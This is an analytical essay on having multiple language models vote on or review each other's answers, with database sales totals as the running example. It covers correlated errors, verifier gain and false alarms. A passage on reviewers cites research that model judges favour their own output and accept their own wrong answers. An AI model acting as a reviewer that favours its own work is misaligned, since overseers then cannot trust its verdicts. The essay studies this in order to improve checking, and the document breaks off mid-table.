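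| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The jury did best on every benchmark, although its lead over self-consistency on GPQA could be due to chance. On AIME 2024 it picked a correct solution whenever Qwen had written one, but its 20-point gain is six problems out of 30. The 7-point gain on OlympiadBench is stronger evidence because that set has far more problems. Self-scoring was no better than counting votes and usually worse. The overall pattern held when DeepSeek wrote the solutions instead of Qwen.

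Some of the jury's advantage may come from its members being better at the problems than Qwen. To test this, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from each of the same models, so that average accuracy was equal. The mixed panels were still 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024. But on AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points, so the evidence for a large benefit from diversity alone comes from one set of 30 problems. The result also depends on which models are on the panel. When all four models answered AIME 2024 directly, their vote was right 70% of the time, and removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to 77%.

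Liu also found that agreement among one model's answers can be a better confidence signal than agreement between models. On AIME 2024, mixed panels chose more right answers, but their agreement was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC 10 to 13 points lower. The choice of method might therefore depend on whether a system needs the best answer or needs to know which answers to distrust.

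The experiment closest to database queries used HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks. Two programs rarely have identical text, so Liu ran them on the same inputs, about 25 per task, and counted them as agreeing if all their outputs matched. The four models' programs agreed on 147 tasks, and 95.2% of those programs passed separate tests. On the other 17 tasks, the programs selected by vote passed only 52.9% of the time. Disagreement was a useful warning, but voting was slightly less accurate overall (90.9%) than the best single model (93.3%).

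### The chance of one shared wrong answer

If all the models give the same wrong answer, comparing them can't reveal the error. Liu derives a formula for how often this happens:

F = sᴹ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)],

with k = 1/ρ − 1. The symbols have these meanings:

- *F* is the share of all questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. Liu calls it the shared-error floor.
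- *M* is the number of models.
- *a* is their average accuracy.
- ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions.
- *s* is the shared-answer rate, the chance that a model that errs gives the particular wrong answer that other erring models also tend to give.
- *k* has no meaning of its own and just puts the correlation into a convenient form.

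The formula assumes that questions vary in difficulty but that each question is equally hard for every model, so each model is very likely to be right on an easy question and likely to be wrong on a hard one. The product of the bracketed fractions is the chance that all the models err, and sᴹ is the chance that, if they do, they all give the common wrong answer.

Take three models with an accuracy of 0.9, an error correlation of 0.3 and a shared-answer rate of 0.5. Then k = 1/0.3 − 1 = 7/3, and the fractions are 0.1, 0.37 and 0.515:

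| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One model is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| A second is wrong, if one is | 10% | 37% |
| The third is wrong, if two are | 10% | 51.5% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| All three give the same wrong answer | 0.0125% | 0.24% |

A correlation of 0.3 between the models' errors makes undetectable errors 19 times as common, raising them from about one to about 24 in 10,000 questions.

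Real correlations may be higher. Liu measured average correlations of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different companies. With a correlation of 0.47, all three models in the example would be wrong 3.5% of the time. If the errors of the three models that were each right 80% of the time had this same correlation, and their wrong answers always matched, the majority would be right 81.8% of the time instead of 89.6%.

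Liu checked the formula against the four-model panel. The last column uses an extended version that allows several popular wrong answers per question, replacing sᴹ with s₁ᴹ + s₂ᴹ + … for the share of errors that go to each:

| Benchmark | Panel unanimous | Right when unanimous | Same wrong answer from all four | Formula above | Extended formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
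| GSM8K | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% | 41.1% | 15.5% |

The simple formula helps explain how shared errors arise but doesn't reliably predict how many there will be. It predicts an eighth of the actual number on OlympiadBench and nearly three times the actual number on MMLU-Pro. The extended version is much closer, though it still predicts only slightly more than half of the shared errors on OlympiadBench. Both versions need values for *a*, ρ and *s*, which take a few hundred questions with known answers to measure.

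The table also shows that unanimous answers are much more reliable on some tasks than on others. When all four models agreed, they were almost certainly right on MATH-500 but wrong on 30% of the MMLU-Pro questions. A company can't assume that the MATH-500 figure applies to its sales reports.

### How often models share their errors

Liu tested a handful of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured overlap on a much larger scale, using models' answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

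| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer somewhat more often if they came from the same company. The same was true of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company, size and basic design. Better models may therefore not make cross-checking more reliable. They make fewer errors, but when two of them are both wrong, comparing their answers is less likely to reveal it.

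Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same error. This would affect accurate models most, because they make few real errors and are more likely to reach the correct answer. Random choice is also too low a baseline when one wrong option is much more plausible than the others, because two models could both choose it without having anything special in common.

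Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, dealt with tempting options in a study of 38 models, including GPT-5.6. For each pair and each question, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers would match anyway. They then calculated

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

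so a pair that shares no more errors than expected scores 0. The agreement rate here counts matching wrong answers as a share of all the cases in which at least one of the two models was wrong.

Tieman and Markou also measured how differently two models write, by testing how much one model's text helped a file-compression program shorten the other's. Across ten benchmarks, the pairs with the most similar writing had an average κ of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for the most different pairs, which is still above zero. Choosing models that write differently may therefore help a little, although they did not test whether a panel chosen this way gives better answers.

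Using models from different companies seems to reduce shared errors less than one might expect. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), pairs of models with the same origins gave the same wrong answer to 42.0% of the questions that both missed, compared with 43.9% for pairs with different origins. Both figures were 10 to 12 points above chance. Liu and Kim and colleagues found more overlap among related models, but in both studies unrelated models still shared many errors.

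A formula in *Odds Law* (2026) shows what such correlations do to a large panel. If *n* voters have a correlation of γ, their vote varies about as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/γ. With Liu's correlation of 0.47, three models are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and no number of additional models brings the total above 2.1. The same paper proves that if some questions push every voter's chance of being right below one half, a majority vote gets those questions wrong no matter how many voters there are.

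Models also share errors on open numerical questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimation, which means roughly estimating an unfamiliar quantity. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Errors in the answer key explained little of this. Removing the 5.5% of questions flagged as possibly having a wrong key changed the models' average errors only slightly. However, the correlation could be quite different for sales totals, because they rely on data that the model can look up, while a rough estimate relies on what the model remembers about the world.

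Checking with a second model can still remove many errors. *Dealing with Hallucinations* describes a test in which models sorted customers' messages into categories such as billing and refunds. With one model, 14.1% of the labels were wrong. When people handled the 12.6% of messages on which two models disagreed, the error rate fell to 3.7%. With five models, people handled 28.1% of the messages and the error rate fell to 0.7%. The 3.7% rate seems too high for the page's explanation, which is that the models' mistakes are mostly independent. If two models each erred independently on 14.1% of messages, both would be wrong on only 2% of them, and they would choose the same wrong label on even fewer.

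### Fifteen models vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a majority vote that was less accurate than one of the models voting. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% right, and the majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

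The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and about 10 points above the models' average of 74.6%, so the researchers' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too harsh. They conclude that better models or access to legal sources would help. The vote was less accurate than the top four models partly because every model had an equal vote, including two that were right less than 60% of the time. The researchers didn't report a vote among the best four, the panel a sensible user would choose.

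At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is very weak evidence for the researchers' view that the group collectively knows the answer, because if 15 models each picked one of four options at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Some of the hardest questions were unfair. Several asked about a document that the models didn't have, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". When models agreed on a wrong option in these cases, the cause may have been the question more than the models. Even so, a company that has tested its models on its own questions and found one clearly better than the rest may do worse by letting the others outvote it. It can still treat their disagreement as a warning that the best model's answer may be wrong.

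### Why multiple choice makes errors coincide

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where models that make different mistakes can end up choosing the same wrong answer. Suppose a test asks for the shop's March sales and offers 250, 490, 290 and 220. Three models that read the table directly make different mistakes and get 225, 215 and 230. None of these is an option, so all three might choose 220 as the nearest. Without the options, they would have given three different answers, and anyone comparing them would have seen the disagreement.

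If a question has three wrong options, two models that guess at random and both get it wrong will choose the same option a third of the time. Test writers increase this overlap by basing wrong options on common mistakes, such as 490 here. This probably matters more than the number of options. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, yet it had by far the highest rate of shared wrong answers in Liu's study.

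Some of the measurements also exaggerate the overlap. Liu estimates *s* as the share of wrong answers that match the most common wrong answer to the same question. On GSM8K, where answers are numbers rather than multiple-choice options, *s* was 0.94. But most GSM8K questions are easy for these models, and when only one model out of four is wrong, its answer counts as a match because it is the only wrong answer. The 87% from the Colombian test may be too high for the same reason.

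Models can make the same error even when they have no options to choose from. Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Liu describes GPQA as multiple choice, but the answers printed for these questions are numbers and phrases, so the models appear to have answered freely. On two of the six, the models were right and the scoring program failed to recognise their answer. On one of the other four, every model gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, the usual unit in chemistry, while the reference answer was the same quantity in kilojoules per gram, 11.44. On another, all four made the same simplifying assumption about a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

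These errors are more like mistakes in business data than slips in arithmetic, because the models calculated consistently but shared a convention or an assumption. Four models would make the same kind of mistake if they all reported sales before refunds to someone who wanted sales after refunds.

### Slips and misreadings in a total

How well comparing models works for a sales total depends mostly on what causes the errors. Here are some invented results for March, for which the right answer is 250:

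| What happens | Model A | Model B | Model C | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B skips an order and C adds wrongly | 250 | 220 | 240 | Three different answers |
| Only C makes the faulty join | 250 | 250 | 490 | A majority for 250 |
| A and B make the faulty join | 490 | 490 | 250 | A majority for 490 |
| All three make the faulty join | 490 | 490 | 490 | Complete agreement |

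A model can skip any of the orders, copy any amount wrongly or make a mistake at any step of the addition, and different slips usually produce different totals. Two models are unlikely to make the same slip on a long table, so if they get the same total, it is probably free of slips.

Models that make the same faulty join all get 490, because the database executes the join exactly. Their totals match to the last digit even if their queries are written quite differently. A missing DISTINCT has the same effect. For mistakes like these, exact agreement shows only that the models computed the same thing.

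Different models sometimes make the same errors. For example, Ait Hou and colleagues found that both Qwen and Gemma models tend to turn odd counts into even ones. Comparing a Qwen model's answers with those of Llama, which does not do this, would catch many of these errors.

Liu's formula can underestimate shared errors when they have this mixture of causes. In the example with three models, *s* was 0.5 for every question. Suppose instead that half the questions lead to slips, which never produce matching answers, and half lead to a misreading, which always does. The average of *s* is still 0.5, but all three models now give the same wrong answer on 0.95% of questions. That is half of the 1.9% that they all miss, and four times the 0.24% from the formula. A company therefore needs to know how often its questions lead to a particular misreading, not just the average rate of shared answers.

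When models disagree, the majority can be wrong. In the third row of the table, a majority vote would replace the one correct total with 490. If one model answers 250 and another 220, they may have calculated equally well and differ only over whether to deduct refunds. More models can't settle that question, but the disagreement shows that someone should ask it.

Comparing more than the final figure can reveal differences that the figure hides. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* describes checking whether different queries use the same tables, columns and values. The shop's faulty join happens to give the right total for April sales, so comparing results would find nothing, but comparing tables would show that one model used the items table and another didn't. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) applies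 a similar idea to prose, comparing several models' answers piece by piece. Neither comparison helps when every model makes the same choice.

### The missing evidence on tables

No study discussed here measures how often models from different companies return the same wrong figure from a database. Research on agreement in text-to-SQL mostly compares repeated queries from one system, and research on shared errors mostly uses examination questions. The programming tests come closest, because a written specification and a set of test inputs resemble a question and a database. But the programmers and agents had far more precise instructions than most business users give.

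Different models may make many of the same errors. Both people and models leave out DISTINCT and write joins that repeat rows, which suggests that some mistakes are easy for anyone writing SQL to make. A misleading column name or an unwritten accounting rule can also lead every model that sees the same database to the same error. But a large database has many tables, joins and filters to get wrong, so wrong results could vary more than wrong answers to a multiple-choice question.

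The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give several current models the same few hundred questions on databases with corrected reference answers, run every query, and keep the wrong results instead of just marking them as failures. For each pair of models, they could then count how often both were wrong and how often they gave the same wrong result. They would need to count slips, faulty joins, wrong filters and ambiguous questions separately, because an overall average would hide which kinds of error the models tend to share. They should also include questions whose obvious reading is wrong, such as the one about chemical sites where the location column was no longer used. Without those, the models' agreement could look more trustworthy than it would be on a company's own data.

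## A second model as reviewer

When two models solve a problem separately and disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong. A verifier model judges whether a finished answer is right instead of solving the problem again. In the shop example, a second solver would write its own query for March sales, while a verifier would read the first model's query and its result, 490, and accept or reject them.

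A reviewer can explain its objection. If a second solver returns 250 instead of 490, the disagreement shows only that at least one answer is wrong. A reviewer can point out that the join repeats Ana's first order, which the first model can use to correct its answer. The disadvantage is that the reviewer starts from the first model's answer and can accept 490 simply by overlooking the mistake, while a solver that never sees 490 would have to make the same mistake to reach it.

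### When judging is easier than solving

Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but checking a completed grid takes one look at each row, column and box. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks. Review helped most with Sudoku, logical formulas and two sets of mathematics problems. It helped less with questions of fact, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. (The paper also describes multiplying two matrices as a task with no shortcut for checking. Ordinary code does have one. To test whether C = AB, it can pick a random column of numbers x and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which takes far less arithmetic than computing AB.)

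Rejecting a sales total can take much less work than confirming one. Knowing that all five orders total 290 is enough to reject a March total of 490, but confirming 250 means adding up the March orders again. It therefore makes more sense to have the reviewer look for particular faults and leave the adding to code.

Reviewing a query is less work than rereading the data, because the query can be ten lines long even when the table has a million rows. But the reviewer still has to interpret the question, and can misread it just as the first model did.

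### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer can judge only from what the system shows it, and each kind of evidence can also mislead:

| What the reviewer gets | What this can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | The wrong kind of answer, such as a list instead of a total | 490 is a believable figure |
| Query | The join to items, or a missing DISTINCT | A valid, tidy query looks correct |
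| Description of the tables | One order can have several items | The description may be out of date |
| First rows of the result | Blanks or unexpected columns | A total has only one row |
| Rows behind the total | Order 1 appears twice | In a large table, the fault may be further down |
| The first model's reasoning | An assumption, such as ignoring refunds | The reviewer may adopt the same assumption |

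The reviewer can't detect the faulty join from the query alone, because the SQL doesn't show whether an order can have several items. It needs a description of the tables or permission to look at them. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar case in software. One reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. A file outside the change under review showed that the app already handled missing products, so a reviewer able to open that file had grounds to drop the warning.

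A reviewer's access to the database probably matters a lot. In a test by Gong and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged its own queries without outside information and found only 10% of the wrong ones. The agent that audited BIRD by running test queries found 86% of the errors on a separate list. That agent also had a newer model and was reviewing people's mistakes instead of its own, so access doesn't explain the whole difference.

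The first model's reasoning is the riskiest thing to show the reviewer. It may help by stating an assumption that the query leaves implicit. But Cheng and colleagues found that a wrong draft biases new solutions towards it even when the prompt says the draft is wrong, and a persuasive explanation could affect a reviewer the same way.

Even the question can influence how a reviewer reads the query. A reviewer that has just read "What were our sales in March?" will tend to see `SUM(o.amount)` as March sales. A system could instead have the reviewer describe what the query computes before it sees the question. A careful description would be "each order's amount, added once for every item in the order", which is hard to mistake for sales. This only helps if the reviewer knows about the items and describes the query carefully.

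### A reviewer that rejects only clear contradictions

The database system that Varadharajan and colleagues built for the software company DevRev has two model reviewers. GPT-5.2 writes the queries, and both reviewers run on GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The final reviewer sees the query and the start of its result, and has instructions to be lenient. It should accept an empty result if the filters are restrictive, accept anything "directionally plausible", and reject only clear contradictions.

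Those instructions would probably lead to these verdicts on the shop's March sales:

| Result | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Accept | It is a plausible total |
| 490 | Accept | It is a plausible total |
| Blank, from `month = 'march'` | Could go either way | The filter might explain it |
| A list of four orders | Reject | The question asks for one figure |

The reviewer can see the join in the query, but the join doesn't contradict the question, so the reviewer's instructions give it no reason to reject 490. The instructions are lenient because a rejected query gets rewritten, and rewriting can break a correct query.

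The other reviewer reads the query before it runs and has a better chance of catching the shop's fault. Its instructions describe that fault almost exactly: check that joins use suitable columns, that the level of detail fits the question, and that the query handles rows repeated by a join. The researchers didn't test the system without either reviewer, so we don't know how often this reviewer catches such faults. When they removed the chain of deterministic checks, accuracy fell by 5.9 points.

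The system's reported accuracy of 91.7% on 900 questions comes from the judgments of GPT-5.2, the same model that wrote the queries. It saw the question, the query, a description of the tables and the first five rows of the result. It had no reference answers, so it could also have missed an error like 490. On 120 questions from Spider 2.0 with public reference answers, the system got 85.8% right. This figure is more reliable because it is based on reference answers, but the questions are different, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the judge's errors.

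### Verifier gain

A reviewer's recall and false-alarm rate don't directly show how much better the accepted answers are. For this, Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If *a* is the accuracy before review, *r* the reviewer's recall and *q* its false-alarm rate, then

gain = a(1 − q) / [a(1 − q) + (1 − a)(1 − r)] − a.

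The numerator is the share of answers that are right and accepted, and the square brackets add those that are wrong and accepted. The gain is positive whenever *r* is greater than *q*, so a reviewer helps if it flags wrong answers more often than right ones. Here is the gain from one reviewer, with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, on answers from three different solvers:

| Right before review | Right among accepted answers | Gain |
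|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.2% | 19.2 points |
| 80% | 90.0% | 10.0 points |
| 95% | 97.7% | 2.7 points |

The formula also puts the earlier SQL results on a common scale. The gain was only about 1 point when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed its own queries, compared with about 9 points when SQLens checked the same queries using its combined signals.

Lu and colleagues intended the measure to predict the gain from sampling new answers until the verifier accepts one. They tested this with 144 solver-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted and actual gains matched more closely as the number of attempts rose.

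The prediction can be far off when a model repeats its errors. Suppose a model always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 20. With the reviewer in the table, the calculated gain is 10 points. But resampling produces the same wrong answers until the reviewer accepts them, so accuracy stays at 80%. The system achieves the gain only if it withholds rejected answers instead of resampling. It would then show 80 answers, 72 of them right, and leave 20 questions unanswered.

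### Reviewing the same model, a relative or a stranger

Lu and colleagues compared models reviewing their own solutions, those of another model in the same family (such as a smaller Qwen3), and those of a model from a different family. The average gain was smallest for self-review, slightly larger within a family and largest between families. Self-review produced almost no gain for the stronger reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1.

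Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. A company that upgrades its model and still has the model review its own answers might therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

One likely reason for the small gain from self-review is that strong reasoning models already check their work as they go, which leaves fewer errors for a second review to find. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

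Simple arithmetic may also explain part of the pattern. A strong model that reviews itself is reviewing a strong solver, while its partners from other families are often weaker. As the table above shows, the same reviewer has a much larger gain on a weaker solver's answers. But this doesn't explain why strong models accept more of their own wrong answers, since that rate counts only the wrong ones. (A strong solver's few remaining errors could also simply be harder to spot.)

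### Preference for their own output

Models that act as judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. Lu and colleagues cite *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) on this tendency. A reviewer model with this preference could accept a wrong sales total because the answer resembles what it would have written.

Lu and colleagues tested for this by turning each written solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measuring how similar two models' solutions were on average. The more similar the solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, greater similarity also went with a smaller gain.

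This result could have two causes. The reviewer might be more likely to accept reasoning in a familiar style, or it might make the same mistake independently, since models share many of their errors. Removing the explanation and showing only the query should help with the first problem but not the second. If both models interpret "customers" as rows with a customer's name, the reviewer will accept `COUNT(customer)` however the system presents it.

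### Nine hundred reviews

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, studied reviews of longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean. Five errors were then planted in each of the 30 pieces, 150 in all, covering false facts, contradictions, missing context, poor handling of failures and missing functions. The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6 itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every piece was reviewed three times under each of ten arrangements, for a total of 900 sessions.

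The main comparison is between pairs of reviews, all of which saw only the finished piece:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

A Claude review paired with a GPT-5.4 review clearly found more errors than two Claude reviews, but this doesn't show that the benefit came from mixing models. GPT-5.4 may just be a better reviewer of these pieces, since a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews together. Against two GPT-5.4 reviews, which is a fairer comparison, the mixed pair's advantage was only 4.1 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.1 to 10.3, so the true benefit of mixing could be fairly large or zero.

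There is some evidence that different models find different errors. Two reviews by the same model overlapped on 52% to 62% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% for a review by Claude and one by an outside model. Using a weak outside model still did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% of the errors per review when it also saw the original request, compared with 27% for Claude in a fresh session.

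The experiment also varied what the reviewer saw. Hiding the original request from the outside reviewers hardly changed GPT-5.4's F1 score (32.3% with the request, 32.1% without). Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 26.8% to 29.0% and Flash's from 24.0% to 27.0%, but Song didn't test these gains for significance, and most of Flash's disappears if failed sessions count as zero. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed a piece in the conversation that had produced it and 28.6% in a fresh session without the request, a difference that could easily be chance. A repeated review in the old conversation scored 21.7%, significantly lower than the review in the fresh session. The evidence against asking for a second review in the same conversation is therefore stronger than the evidence for hiding the conversation or the request.

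Outside reviewers sometimes objected to things because they didn't know about them. Of the 1,995 objections that matched no planted error, a keyword search attributed 187 to this lack of knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer said that a real tool or feature did not exist. A reviewer could similarly object to a correct database function because it is newer than the reviewer's training data.

Song is candid about weaknesses in the data, and several of them affect the main result:

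- The records of Claude's reviews don't include its original output. Song excluded one whole run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.
- Claude's three remaining runs of fresh reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors. The main comparison uses the run with 56. Other combinations of runs gave 30.0% to 42.7% for two Claude reviews and 44.7% to 56.7% for mixed pairs.
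- A program decided which objections matched a planted error, partly by comparing them with Korean keywords. In the run with 56, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, so the program may have missed some of its correct findings.
- GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and no record shows which folder that was. None of its findings mentions the answer files, but this doesn't rule out access.

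The planted errors also differ from natural ones because, according to the run logs, Claude inserted them deliberately rather than through oversight or misunderstanding. A model that has misread a question will probably misread it again in review, and a different model would be most useful for catching those mistakes. The experiment may therefore underestimate the benefit of having a different model review a query like the shop's.

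All the reviewers were much better at finding errors in the text than at noticing omissions. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the false facts but 21% of the missing functions, and Claude found 48% and 19%. A reviewer could easily miss an order left out of a total, since that is an omission too.

### Reviewers in commercial products

Microsoft offers both review and side-by-side comparison in Researcher, an agent that writes reports from web pages and company documents. In its Critique mode, GPT writes a draft and Claude reviews it, according to a Microsoft help page. The reviewer checks whether the sources are reliable, the report is complete and citations support the main claims, according to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog. It then produces a revised report, so it could introduce errors of its own.

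Microsoft tested Critique on 100 research tasks, running each five times. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, scored Critique 3.33 points higher than Researcher using a single model for breadth and depth, 3.04 higher for presentation and 2.58 higher for factual accuracy. The overall gains were statistically significant, but Microsoft didn't report what a second pass by GPT would have achieved, so the benefit could come from having any second pass. The improvement wasn't significant on the "needle in a haystack" tasks, which sound closest to finding one correct figure among many records.

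The other mode, Council, has a GPT model and a Claude model each write a full report. Microsoft keeps both and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. If both reports put March sales at 490, the summary would list that as a point of agreement, as would any comparison of separate answers.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, uses several models to review changes to code. A changelog entry of 6 November, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), announced that its middle level of review now uses three reviewer models and a further model that combines their findings. Pogorelec describes all three levels:

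| Level | Reviewers | How the system filters findings | Issues caught | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | Another model checks them | 61% | $1.18 |
| Max | 8, from three models | Another model checks and combines them | 67% | $7.90 |

Max costs about 42 times as much as Lite and catches 10 points more. Later in November, GitHub announced that it had added a setting that chooses the level for each change based on its complexity and risk, though Balanced remains the default. The same approach would suit a company's data questions, since a figure for the annual accounts deserves a more expensive review than one for a team meeting.

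GitHub's test of mixed models is better than Song's in one respect, because it gave the mixed and single-model arrangements the same budget. At $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in 219 proposed changes, compared with 61.3% for the best arrangement using one model. Since the comparison was with the best single model, this is some evidence that mixing itself helps. However, the gap is under five points on a fairly small benchmark, and the test covered program code rather than totals.

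An earlier GitHub feature, Rubber Duck, has a model from another company review a coding agent's plans and work. GitHub (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and the larger Claude Opus. This suggests that review may be a good alternative to a bigger model, but it doesn't show whether a Claude reviewer would have done as well.

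Voting, which Lite uses, has a drawback for reviewers that it doesn't have for solvers. If only one of four reviewers accounts for orders with several items, its correct objection may get too few votes. Voting makes sense when there is no other way to choose between answers, but someone can usually check whether an objection is right.

### The case against models checking models

Critics argue that a second model adds another opinion but doesn't verify the answer. The reviewer can misread the question, miss the join or repeat the first model's assumption. Its verdict may change from one run to the next, and its explanation may not show why it accepted an answer. Yet a user who sees that a second model has approved 490 trusts that number more. A deterministic check can also give exact answers to many of the questions a reviewer considers, such as whether an order appears twice.

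These are good reasons not to use a model for anything that code can check. But code can only apply rules that someone has already written, such as that a customer count shouldn't include repeats, and a company's staff will ask about many things that no rule covers. A model can compare an unfamiliar question with an unfamiliar query and detect a mismatch. It can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as it flags wrong answers more often than right ones and the company knows roughly how much more often.

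The two methods also work well together if the reviewer has to support its objection with a test. Suppose it suspects that the join repeats orders. Instead of returning a verdict, it can write a query that compares the number of joined rows with the number of different orders:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id)
FROM orders o
JOIN items i ON i.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.month = 'March';
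```

The database returns 7 and 4, which proves that the join repeats at least one order. The original query sums order amounts over those same rows, so its total must be too high. If the reviewer had been wrong, the two numbers would have matched, and the system could have dropped the objection without involving a person.

Yin's warning about models that write their own tests still applies when a test passes, because the reviewer may have tested the wrong thing. A failed test is more informative because anyone can see what failed. But the reviewer must first identify the join as a possible source of error.

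## False alarms and what to do with a flagged answer

A reviewer that flags joins too readily will catch the shop's mistake, but it will also flag many correct joins. Whether its flags are useful depends on its false-alarm rate and on how many of the answers were wrong.

Suppose a company's system gives 1,000 answers, and a check with 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate goes over all of them:

| | 100 answers wrong | 20 answers wrong |
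|---|---|---|
| Wrong and flagged | 70 | 14 |
| Right and flagged | 90 | 98 |
| All flagged answers | 160 | 112 |
| All passed answers | 840 | 888 |
| Wrong but passed | 30 | 6 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 44% | 12.5% |

The check is equally good in both columns, but in the second one only one flag in eight points to a real error. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *r* the recall and *q* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

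wr / [wr + (1 − w)q].

As models improve, the share of wrong answers, *w*, shrinks, and a larger share of the flagged answers are right. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a check catches 70% of them, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.4% for half the flagged answers to be wrong. A check advertised as catching 70% of errors could therefore be useful or nearly useless, depending on its false-alarm rate and *w*.

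### Company accounts with planted errors

Several current models flag nearly everything on at least one task. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a company's accounts are consistent. Each set of accounts has a balance sheet (what the company owns and owes), an income statement and a cash flow statement, taken from the annual reports of 43 large American companies. Panda created faulty versions by changing one figure at a time by between 0.5% and 20%, or slightly more in a few cases. This produced 1,985 sets of accounts, including the 43 clean ones.

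A program with 15 fixed rules provides a baseline. One rule is that net income must be the same on the income statement and the cash flow statement. The program's recall was 52.8%, and it had no false alarms because Panda used only rules that hold exactly in the clean accounts. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements but only 14% of the errors in comparisons between years. At the strictest setting, the size of an error made almost no difference, because detection depended on whether a rule covered the changed figure.

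Panda then extended the program to 30 rules. Recall and the false-alarm rate both rose to 100%. One of the new rules equated spending on buildings and equipment with all the cash used for investing, even though that cash also includes money spent on buying other companies. Such a rule could be off by more than 1,000% on clean accounts.

The models saw a smaller selection of 105 sets, 43 clean and 62 with an error. Panda had left out cases in which the changed figure wasn't among those shown to the model. Fourteen runs finished:

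| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
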